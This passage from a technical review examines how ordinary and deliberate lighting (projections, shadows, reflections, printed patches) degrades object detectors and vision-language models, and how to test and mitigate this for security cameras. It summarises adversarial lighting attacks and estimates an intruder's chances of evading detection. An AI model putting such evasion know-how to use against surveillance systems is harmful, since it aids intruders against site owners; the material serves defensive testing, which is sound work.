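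The two parts of the first branch, extra training and light removal, affected each detector differently. Extra training alone raised Faster R-CNN's average from 0.63 to 0.80, almost the full gain, and added no time per frame. YOLOv3's average rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with training alone, fell to 0.48 with light removal alone, and reached 0.71 only with both. The combination took 26 milliseconds per frame on one of the graphics cards tested, compared with 21 for the detector alone. Those timings don't include the second branch, which needs additional computing power.

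Feldman and colleagues reported confidence scores for vehicles, not the number of false alarms. Extra training on pictures full of artificial lights could also raise the scores of background objects, so a site that adopted this training would need recordings of its empty yard with the lights flashing to measure any increase in false alarms.

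## What research on deliberate light attacks has shown

Emergency lights disturb detectors unintentionally, but researchers have also studied deliberate attacks, in which a program works out which light would do the most harm and researchers then try it on real objects. They have tested four main kinds: projecting a pattern onto an object, reflecting light onto it, casting a shadow on it, and attaching a printed pattern whose effect can change with the lighting. Most of the targets were traffic signs, vehicles or household objects, and many of the models were classifiers, not detectors.

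### Projected light

The most thorough test of projection comes from Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*. They projected computed patterns onto a real stop sign and filmed it from 1 to 12 metres away. Two of the models they attacked were detectors: YOLOv3, and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN. The other two were traffic-sign classifiers trained on the LISA and GTSRB collections. The attacker had full knowledge of each model. The table gives the share of frames in which the model failed to recognise the sign, at three levels of ambient light (the light already falling on the sign):

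| Model | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| LISA classifier | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |
| GTSRB classifier | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat higher figures for the classifiers, such as 69 and 13 percent at 600 lux.)

An office has about 500 lux, so the attack had largely collapsed at a brightness far below daylight. The reason is that a projector can add light but can't remove any. If the ambient light is $A$ and the projector adds at most $P$, the brightest part of a pattern on an evenly coloured surface can exceed the darkest part by a factor of

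$$\frac{A+P}{A}.$$

A hypothetical projector that adds 500 lux multiplies the light on a surface by 6 when ambient light is 100 lux, by 1.8 at 600 lux and by only 1.03 on a sunny day with 18,000 lux. The camera's exposure time also fell as ambient light increased, from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, so the same projected light contributed about a quarter as much to each pixel.

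Mask R-CNN was the most resistant of the four models. It sometimes recognised the stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern on the surface does not change. However, it took up to 14 times as long as YOLOv3 to process a picture.

Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the same two detectors, again with full knowledge of them. Their target was a model car at a tenth of full size. They also measured how often each detector missed the car without an attack:

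| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

Mask R-CNN missed the car in about a quarter of frames even without the projection, so the projection added 20 percentage points to the miss rate at 100 lux and 6 at 200. At 500 lux, the detector did slightly better with the projection than without it. The paper's headline figure of up to 100 percent success applies to YOLOv3 in the dimmest light, within a narrow range of distances and angles. A full-sized car has a hundred times the surface area of the model car, so the same light spread over it would be a hundredth as strong.

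More recent work has tried to make projections harder to notice and effective from more directions. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) attacked three image classifiers in five small indoor scenes, photographing each scene from 20 viewpoints that they hadn't used to compute the projected pattern. The classifiers named the wrong object in 75 percent of cases, compared with 57 to 58 percent for two earlier methods. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer, it succeeded in only 32 percent of cases. The paper lists camera positions for one scene, in which the camera was never more than 75 centimetres away. Each scene also needed its own computer model, which would no longer match the scene if someone moved the objects.

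### Shadows and reflected light

Sunlight overwhelms a projector's light, but an attacker can use it to cast a shadow or a reflection. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested shadows on traffic-sign classifiers, using a black-box attack that relied only on the classifier's scores. In simulations, they first used shadows that left 43 percent of the sign's lightness, the average in a collection of real shadows. These caused errors on 98 percent of American signs and 90 percent of German ones. Fainter shadows, which left 70 percent of the lightness, still caused errors on 73 percent of American signs and 67 percent of German ones.

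Real shadows also made the classifier fail. In an outdoor video of a speed-limit sign, it was wrong in all 220 frames and gave the same wrong speed limit in 96 percent of them. In four indoor videos, it was wrong in 95 to 100 percent of frames. But for the outdoor video, Zhong and colleagues drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test doesn't show whether a detector would have missed the sign.

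According to Zhong and colleagues, the attack works poorly in weak light or when light comes from several sources. If two equally strong lamps light a surface, for example, blocking one leaves half the light. Because lightness is scaled to perceived brightness, half the light still gives about three quarters of the lightness, which makes a fainter shadow than any in the simulations. Shadows from the sun also move, and in a simulation with eight signs, the errors lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes. Other researchers later proposed a defence in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022).

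*RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used reflected light to attack image and traffic-sign classifiers. Its attacker also needed only the model's scores. Simulated reflections fooled six image classifiers in about 98 to 99.5 percent of cases on average, depending on the shape of the light. In a much smaller physical test, Wang and colleagues shone light on six printed pictures and took 48 photographs per light source from two metres away. The classifiers were wrong in 81 percent of the photographs with sunlight and 88 percent with artificial light.

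Even if all 48 photographs were independent, an observed rate of 81 percent would be compatible with a true rate between about 68 and 90 percent. The photographs showed only six pictures, so the real uncertainty is larger. Wang and colleagues expect the attack to fail in fog and rain. They didn't test it on a detector or a moving object.

### Printed patterns under different lighting

Two studies found that lighting affects how well printed patterns work, but they appear to disagree on whether brighter light makes the patterns more or less effective. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 printed patterns on people while comparing defences. The patterns became less effective as the light increased. They also weakened with distance, with average precision for people rising from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to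 nine metres.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, found that the direction depends on the pattern and the object. They placed patterns computed for YOLOv5 over objects in an indoor scene and recorded the detector's confidence scores. Lower scores mean a more effective pattern:

| Light in the room | Picture of a person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0 |
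| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux | 0.04 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0 | 0.71 |

Under normal lighting with no pattern, the scores were 0.70, 0.67 and 0.92. More light therefore seemed to strengthen the pattern on the person and the bottle but weaken it on the racket. Schack and colleagues also used YOLOv3 to test a pattern that affects a whole scene without covering any object. This pattern stopped working when the picture became so bright that parts of it saturated.

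Differences in camera exposure may explain part of the conflict. Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure, so the picture went from dark to overexposed as they turned up the lamp. The pattern's colours and edges may have been too faint in the darkest pictures and clearer in the brighter ones. Zheng and colleagues used a phone. If it set the exposure automatically, it would have kept the picture at a similar brightness, and extra light would mainly have reduced the noise. The two groups would then have used the same term for different changes to the picture.

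The detector may have missed the racket because of the dark rather than the pattern, since the paper gives no score for the racket at 4 lux and a score of zero at 6 lux. Scores without the pattern at each light level would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them. Zheng and colleagues' result is similarly ambiguous, because people can be easier to detect in better light whether or not they carry a pattern.

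The measurements are also hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues numbered their light levels from one to five without giving them in lux, so their range may not overlap with the other study's 4 to 61 lux. They took 540 frames, or 18 per pattern, to cover five light levels, three distances and many angles. An average over so few frames could hide patterns that work better in brighter light. The differences in design could explain the conflicting results, but there is no proof that they do, and neither study supports a general rule that bright light makes printed patterns harmless.

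Schack and colleagues also showed that simulated lighting is a poor substitute for real lighting. They changed the colour of the light in the room, then simulated the change on a computer as closely as they could. With the pattern in the scene, mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the simulation, so the simulation made the pattern look much more harmful than it was.

### Lighting attacks on vision-language models

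A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and can describe the picture or answer questions about it. A security system might use one to check a detector's alerts before they reach a person. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, tested whether a small patch of coloured light can mislead such models. They chose the light by querying models that match pictures to text labels, and added it digitally to 300 pictures from the COCO dataset. The accuracy of these models fell from 93–98 percent to 11–36 percent.

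The same pictures misled models that Zhao and colleagues hadn't used to choose the light. Six models that had answered 45 to 68 percent of questions correctly fell to 3 to 26 percent. One changed its count of three bears to about a hundred. Another changed a correct "no" to "yes", an error that could matter if the question were whether a clip shows a person.

The physical evidence is much more limited, consisting of videos of household objects, each five to seven seconds long, filmed by a phone on a tripod. Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the ambient light systematically. The attack's success differed between models, and the digital results didn't predict it well. OpenAI's CLIP lost the most accuracy in the digital test but was among the less affected models in the physical one. The question-answering models date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The results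 show that a language component doesn't automatically protect a model from misleading light, but they don't provide an error rate for a current model that checks alerts.

Ordinary changes in lighting can cause some of the same errors as deliberate attacks. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) compared random simulated lighting with lighting that a program had chosen to cause errors. LLaVA-1.5's score for describing pictures accurately fell from 78.6 to 69.0 with random lighting and to 63.7 with the chosen lighting, so random lighting accounted for almost two thirds of the loss. For LLaVA-1.6, it accounted for just over a quarter. An operator using such a model would therefore need to test it in ordinary bad light as well as against deliberate attacks.

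A model that checks the detector's alerts, like a human reviewer, can't catch a person the detector missed, and misleading light could make the model dismiss a correct alert. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one of the two models to stop an alert.

### From traffic signs to a security camera

Ambient light limits projection attacks, but it offers little protection at night. The dimmest light in Lovisotto and colleagues' tests was 120 lux, while the yard has about ten lux under its lamp and less at the fence. By the formula above, a projector would have far more influence there. But it could also saturate the picture, and a camera in infrared mode usually records in black and white, which would remove a pattern's colours. None of these studies tested projections in these conditions.

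On a road, an attacker's pattern has to work as the car approaches and its view of the sign changes. A security camera stays in one place, so the attacker can prepare for a single viewpoint. But an intruder moves, and their clothes fold and turn with every step. Zhou and colleagues say that their projection works only on objects that stand still or move slowly relative to the projector. Lovisotto and colleagues say that traffic signs are easier targets than many other objects because they reflect light well.

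Many attacks assume that the attacker knows the model. An attacker who doesn't must use a pattern computed for another model. Lovisotto and colleagues tested how well patterns transfer between models. At 120 lux, patterns computed for Mask R-CNN hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 in 99 percent of frames, and patterns for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73 percent. At 300 lux, these figures fell to 32 and 4 percent. Patterns for either detector never fooled the GTSRB classifier at 120 lux. *CAPAA* (2025), a study of projections against several classifiers, likewise notes that patterns computed for one classifier often fail on others.

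Google's commercial image-recognition service missed the sign in every tested frame at 120 lux when the pattern was designed to fool either detector. Keeping a model secret is therefore not a reliable defence in dim light. But the tested service dates from 2021 or earlier, and the projection studies used even older detectors, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to current models.

### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

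These limits don't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker doesn't need a method that works everywhere. Zhou and colleagues argue that an attack lasting a few seconds can still cause a crash. That is true if the car misses an obstacle for the whole time it could have braked, but a detector with a high failure rate per frame may still detect the obstacle in time.

In Lovisotto and colleagues' road test, a car drove towards the stop sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour shortly before sunset, while a phone inside filmed the sign from about 18 to 7 metres away. The attack succeeded in every frame against the two classifiers and in at least 77 percent of frames against the two detectors. Covering those 11 metres took about 2.6 to 4 seconds, so at the phone's 240 frames a second, a detector that recognised the sign in the remaining 23 percent of frames would have done so roughly 150 to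 220 times. Whether a real car would have stopped depends on its tracker and braking rules, which the test didn't include.

For a security camera, the intruder has to avoid an alarm during the whole crossing, which lasts about 50 frames in the yard. If failures in different frames were independent, the chances would be:

| Share of frames in which the attack works | Person never detected in 50 frames | Person never detected twice in a row |
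|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 97% | 22% | 96% |
| 77% | below 0.001% | 11% |
| 59% | practically zero | 0.1% |

The last column matters because Frigate, by default, needs two consecutive detections to start a track. An attack that works in 97 percent of frames would therefore usually prevent an alarm, while one that works in 59 percent, like the projection onto the model car at 100 lux, would almost never prevent one. These estimates treat each frame as independent, but real failures aren't. If an attack that works in 77 percent of frames on average worked perfectly on some nights and not at all on others, the chance of an undetected crossing would be close to 77 percent. If it always failed along the same two metres of the path, the chance would be close to zero.

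An intruder with an 11 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But each failed attempt could trigger an alarm, and someone would probably respond before the tenth. On a road, a failed attack may go unnoticed because the car stops at the sign as usual, so the attacker can wait for the next car.

An intruder could practise on an identical camera, where failure would have no consequences. Lovisotto and colleagues' road test suggests that practice can carry over to a real attack, because they reused patterns they had computed indoors at the same light level. Nobody has shown that this works with a walking person and a security camera at night. Even if it did, the light on the chosen night would have to be close to the light during practice.

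## How to measure a detector's tolerance of lighting changes

The studies described so far tested detectors at light levels the researchers chose, so they don't show how much change a particular detector can tolerate. Developers can estimate this by adding artificial disturbances to pictures until the detector fails. The owner of a fixed camera can also send people through the real scene and count how many the system misses.

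### Fixed levels and what they hide

Many benchmarks use a few preset levels of disturbance. COCO-C, which Becker and colleagues describe, applies every kind of disturbance at every level to every COCO picture. Every detector is tested on the same pictures, so the comparison is fair and easy to repeat.

An average over the levels can hide how a detector gets worse. Suppose one detector finds 95, 92, 90, 40 and 33 percent of people at levels one to five, and another finds 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent. Both average 70 percent, but the first finds more people up to level three and fewer beyond it. Even the results for each level don't show where between levels three and four the first detector's sharp drop occurs. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of models that find camouflaged objects, two models had a similar drop between levels three and four when the pictures were blurred.

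The levels also have no common scale. *AegisBench* orders its levels from mild to severe but doesn't match them to measurements from real incidents. It checked this order on the average of 20 pictures, so a higher level can be the milder one in a single picture. In *CrowdCC*, one kind of blur worsened performance by 18 percent at the lightest level and 182 percent at the strongest, while the effects of several other disturbances varied much less between levels. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared pictures, summarizes results at level five for one collection and level two for another, so a reader can't tell from those figures which collection is harder. In its tests, reducing contrast seemed to do more harm than other disturbances, probably because infrared pictures have little contrast to begin with.

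### Searching for the first failure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, searched for the point of failure itself. Their program runs the detector on a normal picture and notes the class and box of the object it recognises best. It then adds a disturbance at a strength of 2.5 percent and runs the detector again. If the class is the same and the boxes overlap enough, it raises the strength by another 2.5 percent. It stops when the output no longer matches, and records that strength as the picture's first-failure coefficient:

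$$F(x)=\min\{\,i : M(\phi(x,i))\not\approx M(x)\,\},\qquad \text{AFFC}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}F(x).$$

Here $\phi(x,i)$ is picture $x$ with the disturbance at strength $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $M$ is the detector's output. If a car's box still matches at 0.225 but not at 0.25, the picture's first-failure coefficient is 0.25. The average first-failure coefficient, AFFC, is the mean of these coefficients over all pictures in the test set $T$.

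Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 100 pictures, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO. These are the averages for the four lighting disturbances, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Disturbance | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun flare | 0.844 (0.136) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.545 (0.367) |
| Shadow | 0.512 (0.038) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.104 (0.160) |
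| Brightening | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.250 (0.287) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.165 (0.278) |
| Darkening | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.885 (0.275) |

Across these and three kinds of weather, Faster R-CNN averaged 0.719, the two YOLO models about 0.43 and Detectron2 0.396. Small differences mean little with so few pictures. The standard error of each YOLO average for brightening is about 0.03, so the 0.01 gap between the two models could easily be chance.

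### An average is not a safe limit

Many pictures can fail before the average failure level is reached. If three pictures first fail at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.70, the average is 0.35, but two of the three have already failed by then. Pettersen and Zhu still use the average to set a limit. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.70 in fog, and they conclude that relying on it is dangerous when the fog is thicker than 70 percent. Their standard deviation was 0.184, so if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, half of the pictures would fail before 0.70 and about one in six before 0.52. Pettersen and Zhu do suggest combining the average with the standard deviation.

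In the darkening results, Detectron2 had a high average of 0.885, but some pictures failed much earlier. Because no coefficient can exceed 1, that average and the standard deviation of 0.275 together imply that at least 6 percent of the pictures failed before the darkening reached half strength. The two figures would also fit a mix in which nine pictures in ten lasted until almost complete darkness and one in ten failed almost at once. For a security camera, the strength at which the first 5 percent of pictures fail would be more useful than the average.

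Even that figure would be too optimistic for people who are hard to see, because the method follows only the object the detector recognises best. In a yard, that might be a parked car with a score of 0.98, even if the detector loses a person at the fence, with a score of 0.57, at the first step. The method also checks only whether the output stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a detector that drew the same box labelled "car" on every picture would score a perfect 1.

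The score also depends heavily on the training and test pictures. In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested a version of YOLOv5s that a racing team had trained to find cones beside a track. It scored 0.867 for brightening and 1.000 for shadow on pictures of racetracks, while the ordinary version scored 0.240 and 0.202 on the driving pictures. A published coefficient therefore can't be assumed to hold for a camera in a yard, even for the same type of network.

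### Strength is not lux

A darkening strength of 0.9 doesn't correspond to any particular number of lux. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that someone would have to calibrate the strengths before using them in practice, for example by matching the fog setting to visibility in metres.

Artificial darkening can also be much easier for a detector to handle than real night. Suppose the program multiplies each pixel value by one minus the darkening strength. At a strength of 0.9, a coat with a value of 60 and a fence with a value of 20 become 6 and 2. The coat is still three times as bright as the fence, and the program has added none of the noise that a real camera would record in such weak light. At 0.975 the values would be 1.5 and 0.5, but an ordinary picture stores only whole numbers, so most of the detail disappears. This would explain why the detectors' confidence stayed high until the darkening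 reached 90 to 95 percent. The large losses that Xu and Mahin and colleagues measured on real night pictures contradict Pettersen and Zhu's conclusion that the models can work effectively at night.

The scales for different disturbances don't match either. Full darkening makes a picture almost black. But if Faster R-CNN really found the right object in every fully brightened picture, those pictures can't have been completely white. So the lower scores for brightening don't prove that too much light is more dangerous than too little.

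*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) uses a physical scale instead. It measures the light on each person as the average number of electrons the sensor collected per pixel inside the person's box. The researchers sorted the results into ten ranges of light, with about 500 correct detections in each. Fewer than 100 people in the real pictures averaged below 100 electrons, so the darkest range had to cover a wide span of light levels, and a sudden drop in performance within it would have been hard to locate. The researchers filled such gaps by generating darker versions of raw sensor data, which keeps the test tied to a physical quantity.

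### When a stronger disturbance does less harm

The first failure marks a clear limit only if the detector keeps failing at every higher strength. Pettersen and Zhu call this monotonicity, and they don't know whether detectors have it. A detector might fail on a picture at 0.10, work from 0.125 to 0.60, and then fail at every higher strength. Their step-by-step search would return 0.10. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, would need about six tests instead of up to 40. But because the detector works at 0.50, the binary search would then test only higher strengths and miss the failure at 0.10.

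Chance can also lower the score. Suppose the program puts the flare in a new random place at each step, and each place has a 3 percent chance of causing a failure at any strength. With steps of 2.5 percent, 46 percent of pictures would fail by half strength. With steps of 1 percent, which Pettersen and Zhu suggest for greater accuracy, 78 percent would fail, although the detector hasn't changed. Keeping the flare in one place while its strength rises would avoid this, and repeating the search with the flare in several different places would show how much position matters.

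### Why similar detectors got such different scores

Faster R-CNN's perfect score for brightening is hard to reconcile with Detectron2's 0.165. Detectron2 is a software library that includes Faster R-CNN and other detectors, and Pettersen and Zhu don't say which of its models they used. If it was a Faster R-CNN model, the basic design can't explain the gap. Different training or a different detection threshold could explain part of it.

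Faster R-CNN's results also vary suspiciously little. Its standard deviation for shadow was only 0.038, so almost all the pictures failed near half strength, regardless of what they showed. That could happen if the shadow program made an abrupt change at that point, or if the comparison of boxes was very lenient below it. Pettersen and Zhu also show a picture in which Faster R-CNN drew several boxes around one car, and acknowledge that using only the best-recognised object may have caused errors. Duplicate boxes could raise the score if any of them counted as a match, or lower it if the highest score passed to a box in a slightly different place.

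To settle the question, someone would have to run both detectors with the same detection threshold, the same rule for merging boxes and the same required overlap, and check every labelled object. Until then, the results are weak evidence that Faster R-CNN tolerates bright light better than other detectors.

### Flat confidence and early failures

Pettersen and Zhu also plotted average confidence against the strength of each disturbance. For all four lighting disturbances, average confidence hardly changed over most of the range, even though many pictures failed early. Detectron2's average coefficient for brightening was 0.165, so at least two thirds of its pictures must have failed before brightening reached half strength.

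Averaging only over the boxes the detector still produces could cause this pattern. Suppose five objects score 0.9 and five score 0.6, for an average of 0.75. If the detector loses all five weaker objects, the average of the remaining boxes rises to 0.90. Counting each lost object as zero would instead give 0.45. The paper doesn't explain how the average treats lost objects, so this is only a possible explanation.

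Two other explanations would work even if lost objects counted as zero. If two cars score 0.91 and 0.90, a slight change in the light can reverse their order. The program then records a failure because the best box is in a different place, but the best score is still about 0.9. An object could also disappear at one step and return at the next, which would fix its coefficient at a low value while barely affecting the average at other strengths. Most of the early failures cannot have been permanent losses that the average counted as zero, because average confidence would then have fallen steeply. A better test would report, at each strength, the share of original objects still found, the average score of those objects, and the average with lost objects counted as zero.

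### Testing a fixed camera on site

Testing with real people in real light avoids the problem of artificial strengths. *AI in video analytics*, a paper by the camera manufacturer Axis, recommends evaluating performance at each site because every installation is different. The tester first lists the lighting conditions the camera has to handle, then has someone walk agreed routes in each while the system runs with its normal settings. The tester writes down the time of every pass, so if the system misses a person who is too dark to see in the recording, the miss still counts. The labels in *ShadowWolf* lacked this safeguard, because people could only label the wolves they could see in the pictures.

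The routes should include the far edge of the area. *SynDORBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a person was present at set distances by day, at night and with night vision. At 23 metres, YOLO11x's accuracy fell below 80 percent, the benchmark's failure limit, even by day.

Suppose that the system raises an alarm when the median score of a track reaches 0.5, and that the tester also records scores below that value. A report for the yard might look like this, with invented figures:

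| Condition | Passes | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result | Range of median scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.81–0.95 |
| Low sun | 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 0.44–0.93 |
| Night, wall lamp | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.53–0.88 |
| Night, lamp and rain | 60 | 2 | 10.1% | 0.38–0.86 |
| Night, headlights facing the camera | 60 | 12 | 30% | 0.04–0.83 |

The system missed 15 of 300 passes, but reporting only this overall rate of 5 percent would hide the 20 percent it missed with headlights facing the camera. The range of scores also shows where the system came close to missing someone. It missed nobody under the wall lamp, but one person scored only 0.53, so a slightly weaker lamp could lead to a miss.

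The fourth column gives upper limits at 95 percent confidence. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent passes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the limit:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A detector that misses nothing in 300 passes could therefore still have a miss rate of about 1 percent. To show that the rate is probably no higher than that in each of the five conditions, the tester would need 300 passes without a miss in each, or 1,500 in total.

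Passes on the same evening aren't fully independent, because they share the same weather, clothing and lamp. Suppose that the tester makes 20 passes on each of 15 nights and that results from the same night have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 passes then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{300}{1+(20-1)\times 0.2}\approx 63$$

independent ones, and the limit after zero misses rises from 1 percent to almost 5. Spreading the same number of passes over more nights would lower it.

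False alarms need a separate test, run mostly on an empty yard. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) measures both kinds of error in its trials of perimeter sensors. According to NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems (PIDS) Evaluation Schemes*, the trials usually cover 250 to 254 days, enough to include many kinds of weather and light. By the same formula, 250 independent days without a false alarm could still be consistent with a false alarm on about one day in 83.

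A tester can also apply the first-failure method to real light. The tester points a dimmable lamp at the camera, brightens it in steps, and at each step measures the light at the lens in lux and has several people cross the yard. Because the result is in lux, another tester can reproduce it. The result applies only to that lamp position, so a test against an intruder who chooses the worst position would require trying many positions.

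A test result can become outdated as lamps age, lenses get dirty and software changes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (2021), written for sites with nuclear material and other valuable assets, includes tests after installation to check that performance hasn't declined.

### What the standards require

IEC published IEC 62676-6, its standard for testing video analysis software, on 18 February 2026. It sets out how to test and grade how well the software recognises objects and events, whereas IEEE 2020-2024 covers the image quality of car cameras. The degrees of difficulty in its binding annex include night, poor light, "high shadows", camera shake and hidden targets, but glare, headlights and flashing lights have no headings of their own. The standard also includes light requirements among the prerequisites for applying it properly.

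A passing grade alone doesn't show that a camera can cope with headlights. IEC guidance covers using an LED monitor as a test target, which makes it easy to show every camera the same scene. But a monitor is far dimmer than a headlight, so it can't cause the same flare in the lens. IEC leaves certification to independent bodies, so buyers should ask the certifier what light levels the test used and whether a lamp shone towards the camera.

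Other documents deal with the finished installation. NSI's *Marking table for BS 8418 2021 CCTV systems* (2021) is a British checklist for auditing remotely monitored cameras. Auditors mark an installer down if there is no evidence of a full demonstration, including detection and image quality in daylight and darkness. The installer also has to supply day and night reference images of the detection areas, which make later changes easier to notice. However, one demonstration in the dark can't establish a miss rate. A 2024 draft of IEC's guidelines for planning video surveillance contains a table of typical lux levels and a chapter on test plans. It also defines a visual check at each camera's location for disturbances from outside the system. The final version may differ.

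The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that operators of critical infrastructure typically require video analysis to perform well enough 24 hours a day. Showing that a detector meets this requirement takes evidence for each lighting condition.

### Results from the field

Elshebli, Erdos and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Weather, Lighting, and Camera Viewpoint*, tested a complete system of detector, tracker and counting line on a real road. They filmed a highway in Győr, Hungary, from three positions on a pedestrian bridge, for one hour in each of five conditions per position. They ran YOLOv8s with a threshold of 0.5 and compared its vehicle counts with manual ones. These are the averages for the three positions:

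| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| Rainy day | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Foggy day | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Clear night | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Rainy night | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The system did best at night, but this doesn't mean that darkness helps. The day recordings come from the morning rush hour, when vehicles hide one another more often, while the night recordings come from a quieter hour in the evening. Steady street lighting also helped. Still, the result shows that night isn't always difficult. Rain at night made no statistically significant difference at any of the three positions.

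The study counted vehicles rather than individual detections, so the tracker could make up for brief gaps in detection. Elshebli and colleagues reported results minute by minute, which revealed short failures that do not show up in the hourly averages. At one position, precision fell to about 78 percent early in the foggy hour and later recovered to about 97 percent.

A test has to use the kind of target that the camera is meant to detect, because darkness that makes a lamp easier to find can make a person beside it harder to find. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* reports road tests of a detector for flashing emergency lights. The detector found the light in over 91 percent of cases by day and over 99 percent at night, when the light stood out more. The range for consistent detection also grew at night, from 40 metres to as much as 60.

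Simpore and Olayemi (2026), in *Toward a Unified Campus Complexity Index for Object Detection in Surveillance Environments*, propose rating the difficulty of a scene from its lighting, crowding, movement and other features. This index could help a tester choose which hours to test, but they haven't yet compared it with a detector's errors. The lighting component was almost the same for their two image collections, at 0.63 and 0.62.

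Elshebli and colleagues found no significant difference between their three camera positions, but all three were at the same height on the same bridge. They also filmed with a phone whose exposure was locked, so it couldn't darken the image in response to headlights as a security camera might. Moving a yard camera so it no longer faces the gate could therefore matter much more than their results suggest.

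## What reduces these failures, and at what cost

Remedies that keep light from reaching the sensor have an advantage, because that light can't saturate the pixels. Operators can also choose a better exposure, record a wider range of brightness, process the picture, retrain the detector or add a second kind of camera. Each remedy addresses only some causes of failure.

### Keeping unwanted light out of the lens

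Turning the yard camera away from the gate keeps headlights out of its picture, which prevents the white patch and the exposure error they cause. It also leaves the gate unwatched, so the site may need another camera that covers the gate from the side.

A lamp just outside the picture can still cause flare. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that a simple hood over the lens can deal with such lamps. The length it needs depends on the lamp's position:

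$$L=\frac{d}{\tan\theta-\tan\varphi}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the hood and $d$ is the width of the lens. The angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are measured from the centre of the view to the lamp and to the edge of the picture, respectively. If the lens is 10 millimetres wide and the picture extends 40 degrees to each side, a 5-millimetre hood keeps light from a lamp at 70 degrees off the glass. A lamp at 48 degrees requires a hood 37 millimetres long, with an opening about 7 centimetres wide so that the hood stays out of the picture.

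A lens hood can't block a lamp that is in the camera's view. According to Alam and colleagues, cameras on vehicles often lack anti-glare coatings because of limits on cost and size. Researchers have filled the space between lens and sensor with liquid, which leaves fewer reflecting surfaces, and have placed an array of electronic shutters in front of the lens to block only the bright source. Both methods require a modified camera.

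Adding light to the scene counteracts veiling glare. In the earlier headlight example, the contrast between a dark coat and a fence under 1 lux of lamplight was only 0.08 with the worse of the two lenses. Increasing the lamplight to 10 lux would raise the contrast to 0.33, because the coat and fence would become ten times brighter while the flare from the headlights stayed the same. The new lamp uses electricity and may disturb the neighbours, and it must not shine into the lens or reflect off wet paving towards it.

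Software can also adjust a lamp and the camera together. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) describes a system that sets an added light and the exposure time by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next setting. The system rates each picture by how well a network can find points it could recognise in another picture. These points help a robot match one picture to the next, but the rating doesn't measure whether a detector finds people.

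### Exposure chosen for the detector

Ordinary auto-exposure aims for a target brightness, whether or not that brightness suits the detector. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* tested an alternative in 2017. The researchers photographed five objects under 50 to 3,200 lux with 64 combinations of shutter time and gain, and recorded which combinations worked best for each detector. They then used a light sensor to choose the combination for the current light. At one setting of the method, mAP rose from 0.48 to 0.57, from 0.38 to 0.51 and from 0.63 to 0.69 for three detectors, and fell from 0.61 to 0.60 for a fourth. All four detectors are now obsolete, but the method needs only a cheap sensor and a table of settings.

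In *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained a network to choose the exposure. It predicts a correction for the next frame from brightness counts in 59 areas of the current frame and features the detector has already calculated. For each training step, they took a pair of pictures with a very wide range of brightness, simulated a badly exposed first frame, applied the predicted correction to the second frame, and ran the detector on it. They judged the exposure only by the detector's errors.

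In simulated tests, the first frame was too bright or too dark by a fixed factor:

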